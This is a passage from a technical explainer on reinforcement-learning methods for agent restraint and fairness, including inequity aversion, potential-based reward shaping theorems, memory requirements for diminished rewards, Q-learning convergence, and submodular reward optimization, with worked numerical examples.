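The sums run over all the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and Hughes and colleagues liken it to envy. The second applies when the agent itself is ahead, which they liken to guilt. The quantity e is a fading record of recent rewards:

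e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. It does a similar job to the window sum, except that old apples fade gradually and the agent compares its record with everyone else's.

The comparison produces a different kind of restraint. Suppose the apple agent has one neighbour, which never collects anything. Each apple the agent takes raises its own record by 1, then by γλ on the next step, and so on, and at every step the agent incurs a penalty of β times the excess. The total penalty for one apple, discounted to the moment of picking, is β/(1 − γ²λ). With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and β = 0.05, this is 0.73, less than the apple's reward of 1, so the agent takes every apple. With β = 0.1 it is 1.45, and the agent takes none. The agent never takes only some of the apples, because the penalty grows linearly with its lead. If the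 neighbour does collect apples, the agent with β = 0.1 can keep level with it without penalty, but has no reason to pull ahead. That leads towards the equal split that Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, which works like Clean Up above, guilt was effective. When all five agents were prone to guilt, two of them consistently cleaned, and the group's total return was large. Envy did not help. Harvest calls for restraint because apples regrow faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In this game guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable.

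The envious agent made the apples last by punishing agents that took too many. It used a beam, available to every agent, that subtracted 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, so the punishment used up much of the group's reward. Guilt-prone agents avoid such losses, but selfish ones can exploit them, so guilt works only if most of the group has it. In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity-aversion penalties, which suggests that inequity aversion helps by giving an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

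The penalty for being ahead can also be too strong. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with a strong penalty stopped eating altogether. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too.

### Fairness when abilities differ

Inequity aversion treats any difference in rewards as a sign that somebody is taking too much, which is often wrong when agents are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years for a previous conviction whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays the other, who stays loyal, the betrayer serves five years and the loyal prisoner three, so comparing only their sentences makes the betrayer look like the victim.

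Demir and colleagues reproduced the problem in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. In this version, the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for earning less than others that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A related method, also meant to promote fairness, rewards agents for keeping their own and others' rewards in a set proportion. Under that method, the low earners aimed the beam at the high earners, since removing them narrowed the gap.

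The remedy is to compare each agent with its own record:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

An agent doing as well as it ever has scores 1, whether its best is two apples or ten. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give more influential agents larger penalties. They replaced global information with estimates that agents pass on to those they can see. In Harvest with unequal rewards, these changes removed the low earners' incentive to target the high earners and raised returns. In Coins, agents took less time to learn to cooperate.

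Of the methods compared here, this one comes closest to what Sun and colleagues asked for, since a strong agent can earn more without looking unfair. But it has a weakness in the case that worried them, because the scale depends on what an agent has actually earned, which may be far below what it could have earned. A weak agent that has never held more than one recent apple scores a full 1 whenever it holds one, so a starving agent can be rated as fully satisfied. The designer must also choose the extra weights by hand.

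All of these methods need information about other agents' rewards, a requirement that Mohamed and colleagues partly removed. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate another agent's reward from what that agent sees and does. With inequity aversion and an added estimate of future rewards, five agents in Clean Up each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Their Nash welfare was 270, nearly four times that of agents that added the others' true rewards to their own, but their total harvest was about 12% smaller.

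This scheme needs more information than diminishing reward shaping does, because each agent has access to the others' observations and actions during training. The version with inequity aversion collapsed when agents could see only the area around them, because the estimate of future rewards became misleading. In Commons Harvest, a restraint game like Harvest, a control group whose agents used no information about each other achieved the highest Nash welfare.

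## Why potential-based shaping cannot create restraint

Diminishing reward shaping takes its name from reward shaping, an older technique with a different purpose. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would seldom reach by chance. Badly chosen rewards can distract the agent from that goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

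In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified the extra rewards that can never change which behaviour is best. This property makes their method, potential-based reward shaping, safe, but it also prevents the method from making a greedy agent restrained.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. A high potential usually marks a promising state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds to its reward

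γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment and the original reward. The potential form is also necessary for this guarantee, because any other added term changes the optimal policies for some environment and some original reward.

The proof of the first half takes a few lines. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaped return is

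[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, only the original rewards, −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

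The same argument works from any state s and any first action a:

shaped Q(s, a) = original Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential lowers or raises all the Q-values in a state together, so the best action remains the best.

Suppose a designer tries to use a potential to make the apple agent wait. The state now records whether the agent left the last apple ("rested") or took it ("sated"). The designer gives the rested state a potential of 5 and the sated state a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

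| State | Action | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Take | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sated | Leave | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Rested | Take | −4 | 10 | 5 |
| Rested | Leave | −0.5 | 9 | 4 |

When later rewards are included, taking an apple is still better than leaving it by exactly 1, whether the agent is sated or rested. A sated agent gets an immediate reward of 4.5 for leaving an apple and only 1 for taking it, but leaving it puts the agent in the rested state. There it must either take an apple for a reward of −4 or stay rested for −0.5 per step.

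An analogy with physics makes the second half of the theorem easier to understand, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) made the analogy exact in *Calculus on MDPs*. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height overall, whatever the route. Jenner and colleagues call an added reward "conservative" if any two endless sequences that begin in the same state collect the same discounted total of it. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly those of the potential form with a bounded potential. They also strengthen the second half of the theorem to cover the common case where a designer knows that some transitions, such as walking through a wall, are impossible. Even then, only potential terms are safe for every remaining environment and every reward, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

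Bahrpeyma warns that this half does not mean every useful shaping reward must have the potential form. A term outside the class can create restraint, but it can also be harmless in a particular environment. For example, the effort penalty of 0.1 per apple is not a potential term, but an agent with the original reward still takes every apple.

### When an episode ends

If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. The agent's actions affect where it finishes, so this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. Reaching the first gives no reward, and reaching the second gives 100. If the first goal has a potential of 1,000, the second 10 and the starting state 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about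 0.10.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. That state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. Grześ earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the final step, but this only moves the problem one step back, to the potentials of the states just before the goals.

The rule also explains why subtracting 2 from every step is harmless in an endless task but makes the apple agent go home when doing so ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the subtraction is the same as giving every state a potential of 20, since 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. If home must have a potential of zero, the step that takes the agent there should have 20 subtracted from it, which equals the discounted total of losing 2 per step forever. Subtracting only 2 from that step gives the agent an incentive to go home.

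A leftover term can even produce restraint. In an undiscounted ten-step episode, an agent that finishes rested with a potential of 5 gains more from leaving the last apple than from taking it. This is restraint by accident, and it affects only that apple. (Paying out a concave function of the running total uses the same algebra, but there the designer wants the final term to count.)

### A potential as a set of starting estimates

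*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) also shows why a potential has no lasting effect. It compares two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives only the original rewards but starts with Q-value estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

Suppose both agents go through the same experiences. The first agent's update includes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the second agent's update, the discounted best next estimate is higher by γΦ(s′), and the old estimate, which is subtracted, is higher by Φ(s). Both agents' estimates therefore change by the same amount, and by induction they differ by Φ(s) throughout learning. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the agents behave identically if they choose by comparing actions within a state, as both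 greedy and epsilon-greedy selection do.

In the apple example, the second agent starts with estimates of 5 for both actions when rested and 0 for both when sated. With a learning rate of 0.5, waiting once in the sated state raises the estimate for waiting to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, while taking one apple from the same initial estimates raises the estimate for taking to only 0.5. The agent may therefore wait often early in training. With enough experience, its estimates approach 10 for taking and 9 for waiting in both states, and it stops waiting. A designer who tested the agent too early could mistake the initial waiting for restraint.

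Starting estimates still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora notes that when the goal is distant, initial values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with problem size, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic. Bahrpeyma limits the equivalence to methods that store a separate estimate for each state and action. It does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

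Potential-based shaping is similarly limited in groups of agents. According to Grześ, it neither adds nor removes Nash equilibria, provided that potentials are zero when episodes end. If taking every apple is a strong agent's best response to its neighbours, no such potential will change that. But if a game has both a greedy and a restrained equilibrium, a potential could affect which one the agents learn, because it alters the course of their training.

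### Why the diminishing factor is different

Sun and colleagues describe the main difference as one of arithmetic: their method multiplies rewards, whereas ordinary shaping adds to them. Bahrpeyma also reserves the word "shaping" for added terms, and by that usage diminishing reward shaping would not be shaping at all. But multiplication cannot be what separates the two, since any multiplied reward can be rewritten as the original reward plus a difference:

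R × F(I) = R + R × [F(I) − 1]

Jenner and colleagues' criterion tests whether the added part, R × [F(I) − 1], has the potential form once the state includes the agent's recent takings. Suppose F is the step to minus one, with a window of three steps and a threshold of 2, and the window starts empty. An agent that never takes an apple receives nothing from the added part. An agent that always takes one receives −2 on every step after the third, and with γ = 0.9 its discounted total is −2 × 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = −14.58. A potential term would give both agents the same total, so the diminishing factor is not potential-based shaping.

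Suppose the agent starts rested and repeats take-take-wait without discounting, under the earlier potential of 5 for the rested state. The potential terms are −5, 0 and +5, which cancel. The shaped rewards are −4, 1 and 5, which total 2 over three steps, just as with the original reward. Taking every apple still averages 1 per step, compared with 2/3 for take-take-wait. The terms would cancel for any other potential on these states, because the agent ends each cycle in the state where it began. The diminishing factor does not cancel, and with the step to minus one it makes take-take-wait the best plan.

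This argument depends on the potential being bounded. If the designer set the potential to −2 times the number of apples the agent had ever taken, the state would never repeat, and without discounting each apple would give a total reward of 1 − 2 = −1. The agent would stop taking apples, because the size of the final potential would grow without limit instead of becoming negligible. With γ = 0.9, the discount eventually outweighs this growth, and taking every apple is best again.

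### The Hunter Prey formula

In Hunter Prey, Sun and colleagues' bonus for approaching the prey is a potential term. The potential is 1 divided by the hunter's distance from the prey, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, and the transformed reward is

[R − Φ(s) + γΦ(s′)] × F(I)

One problem is easy to repair. The potential divides by zero when the hunter and the prey share a square, so a programmer has to choose a value for that case. The more serious problem is that the factor also multiplies the potential terms, which then no longer cancel. Write fₜ for the factor at step t. Collecting the terms that contain each state's potential gives the total

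−f₀Φ(s₀) + γ(f₀ − f₁)Φ(s₁) + γ²(f₁ − f₂)Φ(s₂) + …

If the factor were constant, every term after the first would vanish, but it falls after a catch and rises again as the catch leaves the window. When it rises, the bracket is negative, so the hunter loses reward in proportion to its potential at that moment and does better if it is far from the prey.

Suppose a sated hunter stands next to the prey, where the potential is 1. The hunter retreats to a distance of 5, where the potential is 0.2, and comes back once it is hungry and the factor is 1 again. For the exponential, assume one recent catch worth 1 and τ = 1. Without discounting, the potential terms give the following amounts.

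| Factor while sated | Retreat | Return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary potential) | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Exponential, 0.37 | −0.29 | +0.8 | 0.51 |
| Zero | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minus one | +0.8 | +0.8 | 1.6 |

A hunter that stays beside the prey collects 0 in every row, so the last three formulas reward a pointless trip. (The final row applies the general formula. If the programmer instead replaces the whole reward with −1 while the hunter is sated, as in the printed special case, retreating makes no difference to the reward and returning still earns 0.8.)

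The trip can be worth the time it takes. Suppose a lone hunter earns 1 per catch, each catch reduces the factor to zero for the next ten steps, and new prey always appears on a neighbouring square. If the hunter waits beside the prey, it makes one catch every 11 steps and earns 0.09 per step. If it retreats while sated and returns when hungry, each cycle takes 15 steps but earns 1.8, or 0.12 per step. The formula therefore recreates the bicycle agent's flaw, although the hunter must make a catch before it can collect the bonus again.

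This complicates the 2018 results, because part of the weaker hunter's gain may have come from the stronger hunter backing away to collect the approach bonus a second time, which would look like restraint in the scores. Sun and colleagues did not publish a comparison that separates this effect from actual restraint. The Gathering results do not have this problem because that game had no potential term.

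### Combining restraint with guidance

The remedy is to apply the factor to the task reward alone and then add the potential term at full size:

R × F(I) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Once the state includes the record of recent takings, the first part is an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and action. The theorem then applies, with this diminished reward as the original reward. The potential may help the hunter find prey sooner, but it leaves the best restrained policy unchanged. The hunter now loses 0.8 when it retreats, even while sated, which cancels the 0.8 it gains by returning.

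A designer may want the prey to attract the hunter less while it is sated. This is also possible if the factor goes inside the potential, so that each state's potential carries its own factor:

R × F(I) + γF(I′)Φ(s′) − F(I)Φ(s)

Here I′ is the window sum at the next step. The 2018 formula differs only in using the old factor F(I) for both potentials. Under the corrected formula, with a factor of zero while sated, the retreating hunter earns 0 on the way out, 0.2 when its appetite returns and 0.8 on the way back. A hunter that stays beside the prey earns the same total of 1 when its appetite returns, so retreating brings no advantage.

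According to Bahrpeyma, when potentials change over time, the designer must evaluate the old state with the potential in force when the agent leaves it, and the new state with the potential in force when the agent arrives. Agents that learn from stored experience, as Sun and colleagues' agents did, can violate this general condition in a less obvious way. If a programmer updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the correct form for that step, but the agent's learning target still shifts whenever the potential changes.

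Even a correct potential may not help. Bahrpeyma points out that most of the theory concerns safety, and that far fewer results address when shaping speeds up learning. Experiments with neural networks also depart from the theory. Adding a constant to the potential should not affect behaviour, but in one set of experiments it measurably changed how well shaping worked.

### Potentials that depend on history

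Restraint depends on the past, but even a potential that depends on the past cannot produce it. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) proves this for a potential that depends on the full list of states the agent has visited. The sum telescopes as before, and the shaped Q-value is the original minus the potential of the history so far, which is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action.

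Researchers used this freedom to speed up learning. People named a few subgoals on the way to a goal, and the potential rose each time the agent reached the next one. In three tasks, including a robot pick-and-place task, these agents learned faster than ordinary agents. The same mathematics applies to a potential based on recent apples. It might help an agent discover a good schedule sooner, but the original reward would still determine which schedules are good.

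### Conversions that would remove restraint

Some methods make almost any added reward policy-preserving, so they would undo diminishing reward shaping. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, designed two such methods for intrinsic motivation, which means bonuses for behaviour such as exploring unfamiliar places. An agent can pursue these bonuses so much that it neglects its task.

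Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) gives the agent its bonuses as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting. The bonuses can guide the agent during the episode but add nothing to its final return. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, such as ten steps after the agent receives it, as long as all of them have been subtracted by the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues prove that both methods preserve the optimal policies if no bonus depends on later actions.

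They tested the methods in a grid task where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The bonus for visiting a square shrank with each visit but never reached zero, so an agent could gain by loitering before it finished. In the setting with the largest bonus and patient agents, agents without a bonus never learned to reach the goal reliably. Agents with the ordinary bonus eventually averaged 62 steps per episode. A version of PBIM that first subtracts the average bonus reduced this to 51, and GRM with a ten-step delay reduced it to 38. Plain PBIM failed in this setting. Forbes and colleagues had warned that its large final deduction can temporarily teach an agent to avoid the states near the end of an episode.

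The same guarantee is harmful for an agent meant to show restraint. The restraint term added in the diminished reward depends only on past and current actions, so it meets PBIM's condition. In an undiscounted ten-step episode with the same drop to minus one, taking every apple earns 3 − 7 = −4, while take-take-wait earns 7. If the designer applies PBIM to the restraint term, the greedy agent loses 12 through that term over the first nine steps and gets 12 back on the tenth. Its total returns to 10, and taking every apple is best again.

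GRM would return the same 12 on a different schedule. ADOPS, a later method that Bahrpeyma reviews, would also remove the restraint, but by adjusting the bonus at each step instead of cancelling it later. It uses the agent's own value estimates to make sure that an action that is worse under the task reward stays worse. If the task reward is one point per apple, leaving an apple is such an action.

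These methods can still help a restrained agent explore if the designer uses the diminished reward as the task reward and converts only the exploration bonus. They then keep the bonus from changing the schedule of taking and waiting, as they would for any other task.

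## What the agent must remember and whether learning converges

A diminished reward works as an ordinary reward function only if the agent's state includes enough of its past. Sun and colleagues gave their 2018 agents one extra number, the window sum, which is not enough. They left a theoretical justification of convergence to future work, but a 1992 theorem already provides one for a single agent that keeps its estimates in a table and remembers its last W rewards.

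### Why the window sum is not enough

Under the step to minus one, with W = 3 and a threshold of 2, the same apple gives a reward of 1 or −1 depending on the last three steps. The reward therefore violates the Markov assumption unless the state includes a record of those steps. Adding the window sum to the state is enough to fix the reward, because the factor depends only on that sum.

However, the current state must also determine the probabilities of the next state, and the window sum doesn't, because it gives the number of apples in the window but not when each will leave it. With the last three rewards listed oldest first, the histories (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have a sum of 1. If the agent now takes an apple, (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1), and the sum stays at 1, while (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1), and the sum rises to 2.

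This prevents the agent from following the best plan, take-take-wait, because the window sum is 2 at every step of the plan. The table gives the optimal Q-values for the three histories in the cycle, with γ = 0.9.

| Last three rewards | Window sum | Take | Leave | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 7.01 | 6.31 | take |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 6.68 | 6.31 | take |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 5.78 | 6.31 | leave |

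An agent that sees only the sum must treat these histories alike. If it always takes an apple when the sum is 2, it ends up taking three apples and waiting once. If it always leaves the apple, it takes two and waits twice. Both plans average 1/2 per step instead of 2/3, as does tossing a coin whenever the sum is 2. Under the exponential, the best average without randomising falls from 0.33 to 0.30. The step to zero avoids the problem, since its best plan is to take an apple unless the sum is 3. In Gathering, the map may also help a little, because empty squares show that some agent has picked apples recently.

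The general remedy is to add an ordered record of the last W rewards to the state. After each step the agent adds the newest reward and drops the oldest, so the next record depends only on the current record and the new reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, this multiplies the number of states by up to 2^W, which is 32 for the five-step window in Gathering and 1,024 for the ten-step window in Hunter Prey. The multiplier can be larger when rewards take more than two values. If an agent can collect zero to five apples per step, even a three-step record has 6³ = 216 possible values.

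### A fading record needs only one number

A designer can avoid this growth by replacing the window with a trace z that fades gradually:

z ← λ(z + r)

Here r is the latest original reward and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. With λ = ½, the history (1, 0, 0) gives a trace of 1/8 and (0, 0, 1) gives 1/2, so the trace distinguishes two histories that have the same sum. The next trace depends only on the current one and the new reward. If the designer also computes the diminishing factor from the trace z, adding this one number to the state restores the Markov property.

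The satiation level in rebounding bandits has the same form, but Leqi and colleagues add random noise that the agent cannot observe, so it cannot calculate the level from its own choices. It learns an arm's satiation only when it chooses that arm and sees how far the reward falls short of the base reward. Leqi and colleagues therefore record each arm's shortfall when it was last chosen and the number of steps since then.

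An agent can also use a trace as a compressed memory while its reward still depends on a window. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, prove that under mild conditions, including that λ is a ratio of whole numbers, different finite histories always give different traces. The trace therefore loses no information in principle, but old differences become tiny in practice. In their version, two histories that share their last m observations have traces at most √2 × λ^m apart, which is about 0.0014 for λ = ½ and m = 10. For λ below ½, learning smooth functions of traces is as hard as learning from windows. When traces fade more slowly, they found environments where traces need far less data than windows do. In one test, where a cue at the start of a corridor showed which way to turn at the end, agents with traces coped with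 much longer corridors than agents with windows.

A trace can take any value in a range, so an agent that uses a table must round it into bins. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, give a bound on the return that rounding can cost:

2a / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γb)] × bin width

Here a is the steepest rate at which the reward changes with the trace, and b is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two traces. For the apple agent with λ = ½, γ = 0.9 and the exponential factor with τ = 2, both a and b are ½, and the bound is about 182 bin widths. The trace stays between 0 and 1, so using 1,000 equal bins limits the loss to about 0.18, which is small given that even taking every apple earns about 6.7. The bound does not cover the step functions that Sun and colleagues recommend,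 because their rewards jump at the threshold.

### What Q-learning converges to

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The agent keeps a separate table entry for each of finitely many state-action pairs.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
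- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit to a pair is one example.

The diminished problem can meet all of these conditions. A record of W rewards has finitely many values if the original reward does, and the three factor functions keep the transformed reward bounded. The convergence argument relies on the fact that each update multiplies errors in the next state's value by γ. The diminishing factor doesn't affect this step because it changes only the immediate reward. A designer who rescales the values themselves needs an extra condition.

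The agent learns the policy that is optimal for the transformed reward. Starting from an empty window with γ = 0.9, take-take-wait earns a return of 7.01 under the original reward, while taking every apple would earn 10. More training will not close this gap, because it comes from the restraint the designer wanted.

Q-learning can converge even if the agent's record is incomplete. Kara and Yüksel prove this for a finite set of perceived states and actions, as long as the long-run averages settle and every pair of perceived state and action keeps occurring. The limit solves a problem whose rewards and transition probabilities are averaged over the histories the agent cannot distinguish. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) reaches a similar result. The averages depend on how the agent explores, so a different exploration rule can lead to different values.

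The averaged problem is easy to solve for an apple agent that sees only the window sum and explores by tossing a fair coin at every step. When the sum is 2, the oldest reward in the window is 1 in two of the three equally likely histories. With the step to minus one and γ = 0.9, the estimates at a sum of 2 then converge to 5.38 for taking and 5.24 for leaving. The trained agent takes an apple unless the sum is 3. Because it doesn't remember the individual rewards, it takes 3/4 of the apples instead of the intended 2/3.

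An agent with no record at all learns to take every apple. Under the same coin-toss exploration, taking an apple gives an average reward of 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, and leaving it gives −0.125. Changing the coin's odds does not help, because in every history taking the apple gives at least as much immediate reward as leaving it. The benefit of waiting appears only in later rewards, which the agent cannot connect to its earlier choice.

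More memory often helps, even when it remains incomplete. In an example from Kara and Yüksel, an agent decides when to repair a machine whose breakdowns tend to cluster in time. An agent that saw only whether the machine was working learned to repair it whenever it was broken, at an average discounted cost of about 1.66. One that also remembered the previous step learned to wait until the machine had been broken for two steps, at a cost of about 1.59. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that a related algorithm, soft Q-learning, converges with any form of memory. Learning the values cannot remove the loss due to a poor choice of memory, so the paper treats that choice as a separate optimization problem.

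### Other learners and neural networks

These theorems do not cover the agents that Sun and colleagues trained. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires a table, but the 2018 agents used neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. A network also cannot recover the order of past rewards from an input that contains only their sum.

The agents also learned at the same time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each agent's best policy therefore changes whenever another agent's policy does. Kara and Yüksel note that several studies found that play fails to settle when agents use single-agent algorithms this way. They describe a remedy in which all agents hold their policies fixed during long exploration phases, except for occasional experiments, and revise them only between phases. Q-learning can then converge within each phase. Whether the policies settle from one phase to the next depends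 on further conditions. One is that a suitable equilibrium exists, which remains an open question in general.

Diminishing rewards also make other agents harder to predict, because each agent keeps its record private. A strong neighbour may leave an apple while sated and take it a few steps later. A weak agent that sees only the map cannot tell which to expect, so even a neighbour with a fixed policy looks inconsistent.

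### Slower learning

A longer record also slows learning down. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of steps that Q-learning needs to bring every estimate within ε of its true value grows, for small ε and apart from logarithmic factors, as

1 / [μ(1 − γ)⁴ε²]

where μ is the share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair. If it visits all pairs equally often, 1/μ is simply the number of pairs, so a full ten-step record can multiply the steps needed by 1,024. Uneven visits cost more. An agent that took apples at random nine times out of ten would find itself with an empty ten-step window only once in ten billion steps. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) describes the dependence on 1/μ as unimprovable in general, though an agent may not need accurate values for windows that its final policy never produces.

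The transformation also makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. Under the original reward, taking an apple is worth 1 more than leaving it in every state. In the table above, the smallest difference is 0.37. Since the number of steps needed grows with 1/ε², detecting the smaller difference takes about seven times as many steps, other things being equal.

The learning signal is weakest above the threshold, where both step functions give the same immediate reward whether the agent takes an apple or leaves it. The agent therefore has to learn the value of waiting entirely from later rewards. The step to zero also makes rewards sparser, because an untrained agent that keeps taking apples receives three rewards and then only zeros until it happens to wait.

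Smaller rewards vary less, but that doesn't make up for this. If the apples differ randomly in size and the factor is 0.22, it shrinks the random variation and the average reward by the same proportion, so the agent needs just as many apples as before to estimate their average value. The variation in later, undiminished rewards stays the same, and with that much variation, a difference of 0.22 takes about 20 times as many samples to detect as a difference of 1. Sun and colleagues' charts show how much the agents collected, not how long they took to learn, so the size of the slowdown in their games is unknown.

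### When similar states also count

Under diminishing reward shaping, an apple loses value only because of other recent rewards. In many tasks, a visit to one place also reduces the value of visiting similar places. For example, a drone that has photographed one patch of forest gains little from an overlapping patch. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, studied such tasks with a reward F that depends on the whole set of visited states. F is submodular if, for any set of visits A contained in a larger set B, and any new visit v,

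F(A with v) − F(A) ≥ F(B with v) − F(B)

Each side is a marginal gain, the amount that v adds to what the agent already has. Prajapat and colleagues also assume that F is monotone, meaning that an extra visit never lowers the total.

Diminishing reward shaping does not satisfy this second assumption. When the reward drops to zero past the threshold, with W = 3 and a threshold of 2, an agent that takes apples at steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 gets full reward for each, for a total of 5. If it also takes one at step 3, the total falls to 3, because the last three apples then bring no reward. Under a monotone reward, such as the square root of a total, an extra apple never lowers the reward, so the agent holds back only if something else is worth more.

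Adding every past visit to the state would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total. This holds even without randomness, where the best plan needs only the current state and the time, so finding a good plan is hard even when the agent doesn't have to remember its past visits.

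Their algorithm, Submodular Policy Optimization (SubPO), works as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for several episodes and records the marginal gain of each state it reaches, given the states it has already visited.
2. It credits each action with the marginal gains from that step to the end of the episode, minus a baseline that reduces random variation.
3. It adjusts the policy to make actions with high credit more likely.

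The policy may depend on the current state alone or on the history as well. Prajapat and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first applies to environments close to a bandit problem, where each state has its own action that leads to it from any state with the same high probability. In these environments, a variant of the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best total, and any policy that ordinary gradient steps converge to achieves at least half. The second applies to other environments, where SubPO with a tabular policy achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best total. The curvature c is the largest proportion of a visit's value that other visits can remove.

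That second guarantee is empty for coverage tasks, where a repeat visit adds nothing and so c is 1. Most of the six test tasks were of this kind, so the evidence for SubPO on them comes from experiments. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, an agent trained on ordinary additive rewards stayed in one area with many nests, while SubPO spread its visits. A simulated car rewarded for covering new track learned to drive a course with 13 turns, while an agent trained on additive rewards soon stopped moving. Policies without memory often did as well as those with it, but in a building with two rooms, the agent without memory explored mainly one side, while the agent with memory learned to explore both.

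*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) extended the approach to visits that make each other more valuable, as when atoms work well together in a molecule. The method solves a sequence of ordinary reinforcement learning problems with additive rewards, and its guarantees also depend on curvature.

If the effect of old visits fades, an agent with a short memory can do nearly as well as one that remembers every visit. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies drones that monitor road traffic. A road's value drops to zero when a drone monitors it and recovers to 1 − e^(−βk) of its full value after k steps. If a drone remembers its last m positions, older visits can reduce the current gain by at most a fraction e^(−β(m+1)). With β = 0.4 and m = 3, this fraction is about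 20%, so a single drone that plans optimally with its short memory earns at least about 80% of the best possible total.

For a team, they optimize one drone's policy at a time, which lowers the guarantee to 44% in this case, apart from sampling error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) guarantees half of the best total with a similar one-at-a-time method, but only when returns diminish between agents at the same step and not over time. In tests with equal computing time, Zolfimoselo and colleagues' method matched SubPO for teams of up to six drones and did better for teams of ten or more. With 20 times as much computing time, SubPO earned up to 6% more than their method for teams of up to 15, but less for a team of 30.

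In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) tried to improve SubPO by discarding redundant states from each episode before updating the policy. The algorithm keeps a small random sample of the visited states. It scores each remaining state by how much it would add to a kept state, minus how much that kept state contributes to the whole episode. It then removes the lowest-scoring 65% and repeats until few states are left. With natural logarithms in the sampling rule, this reduces a 700-step car race to about 160 states.

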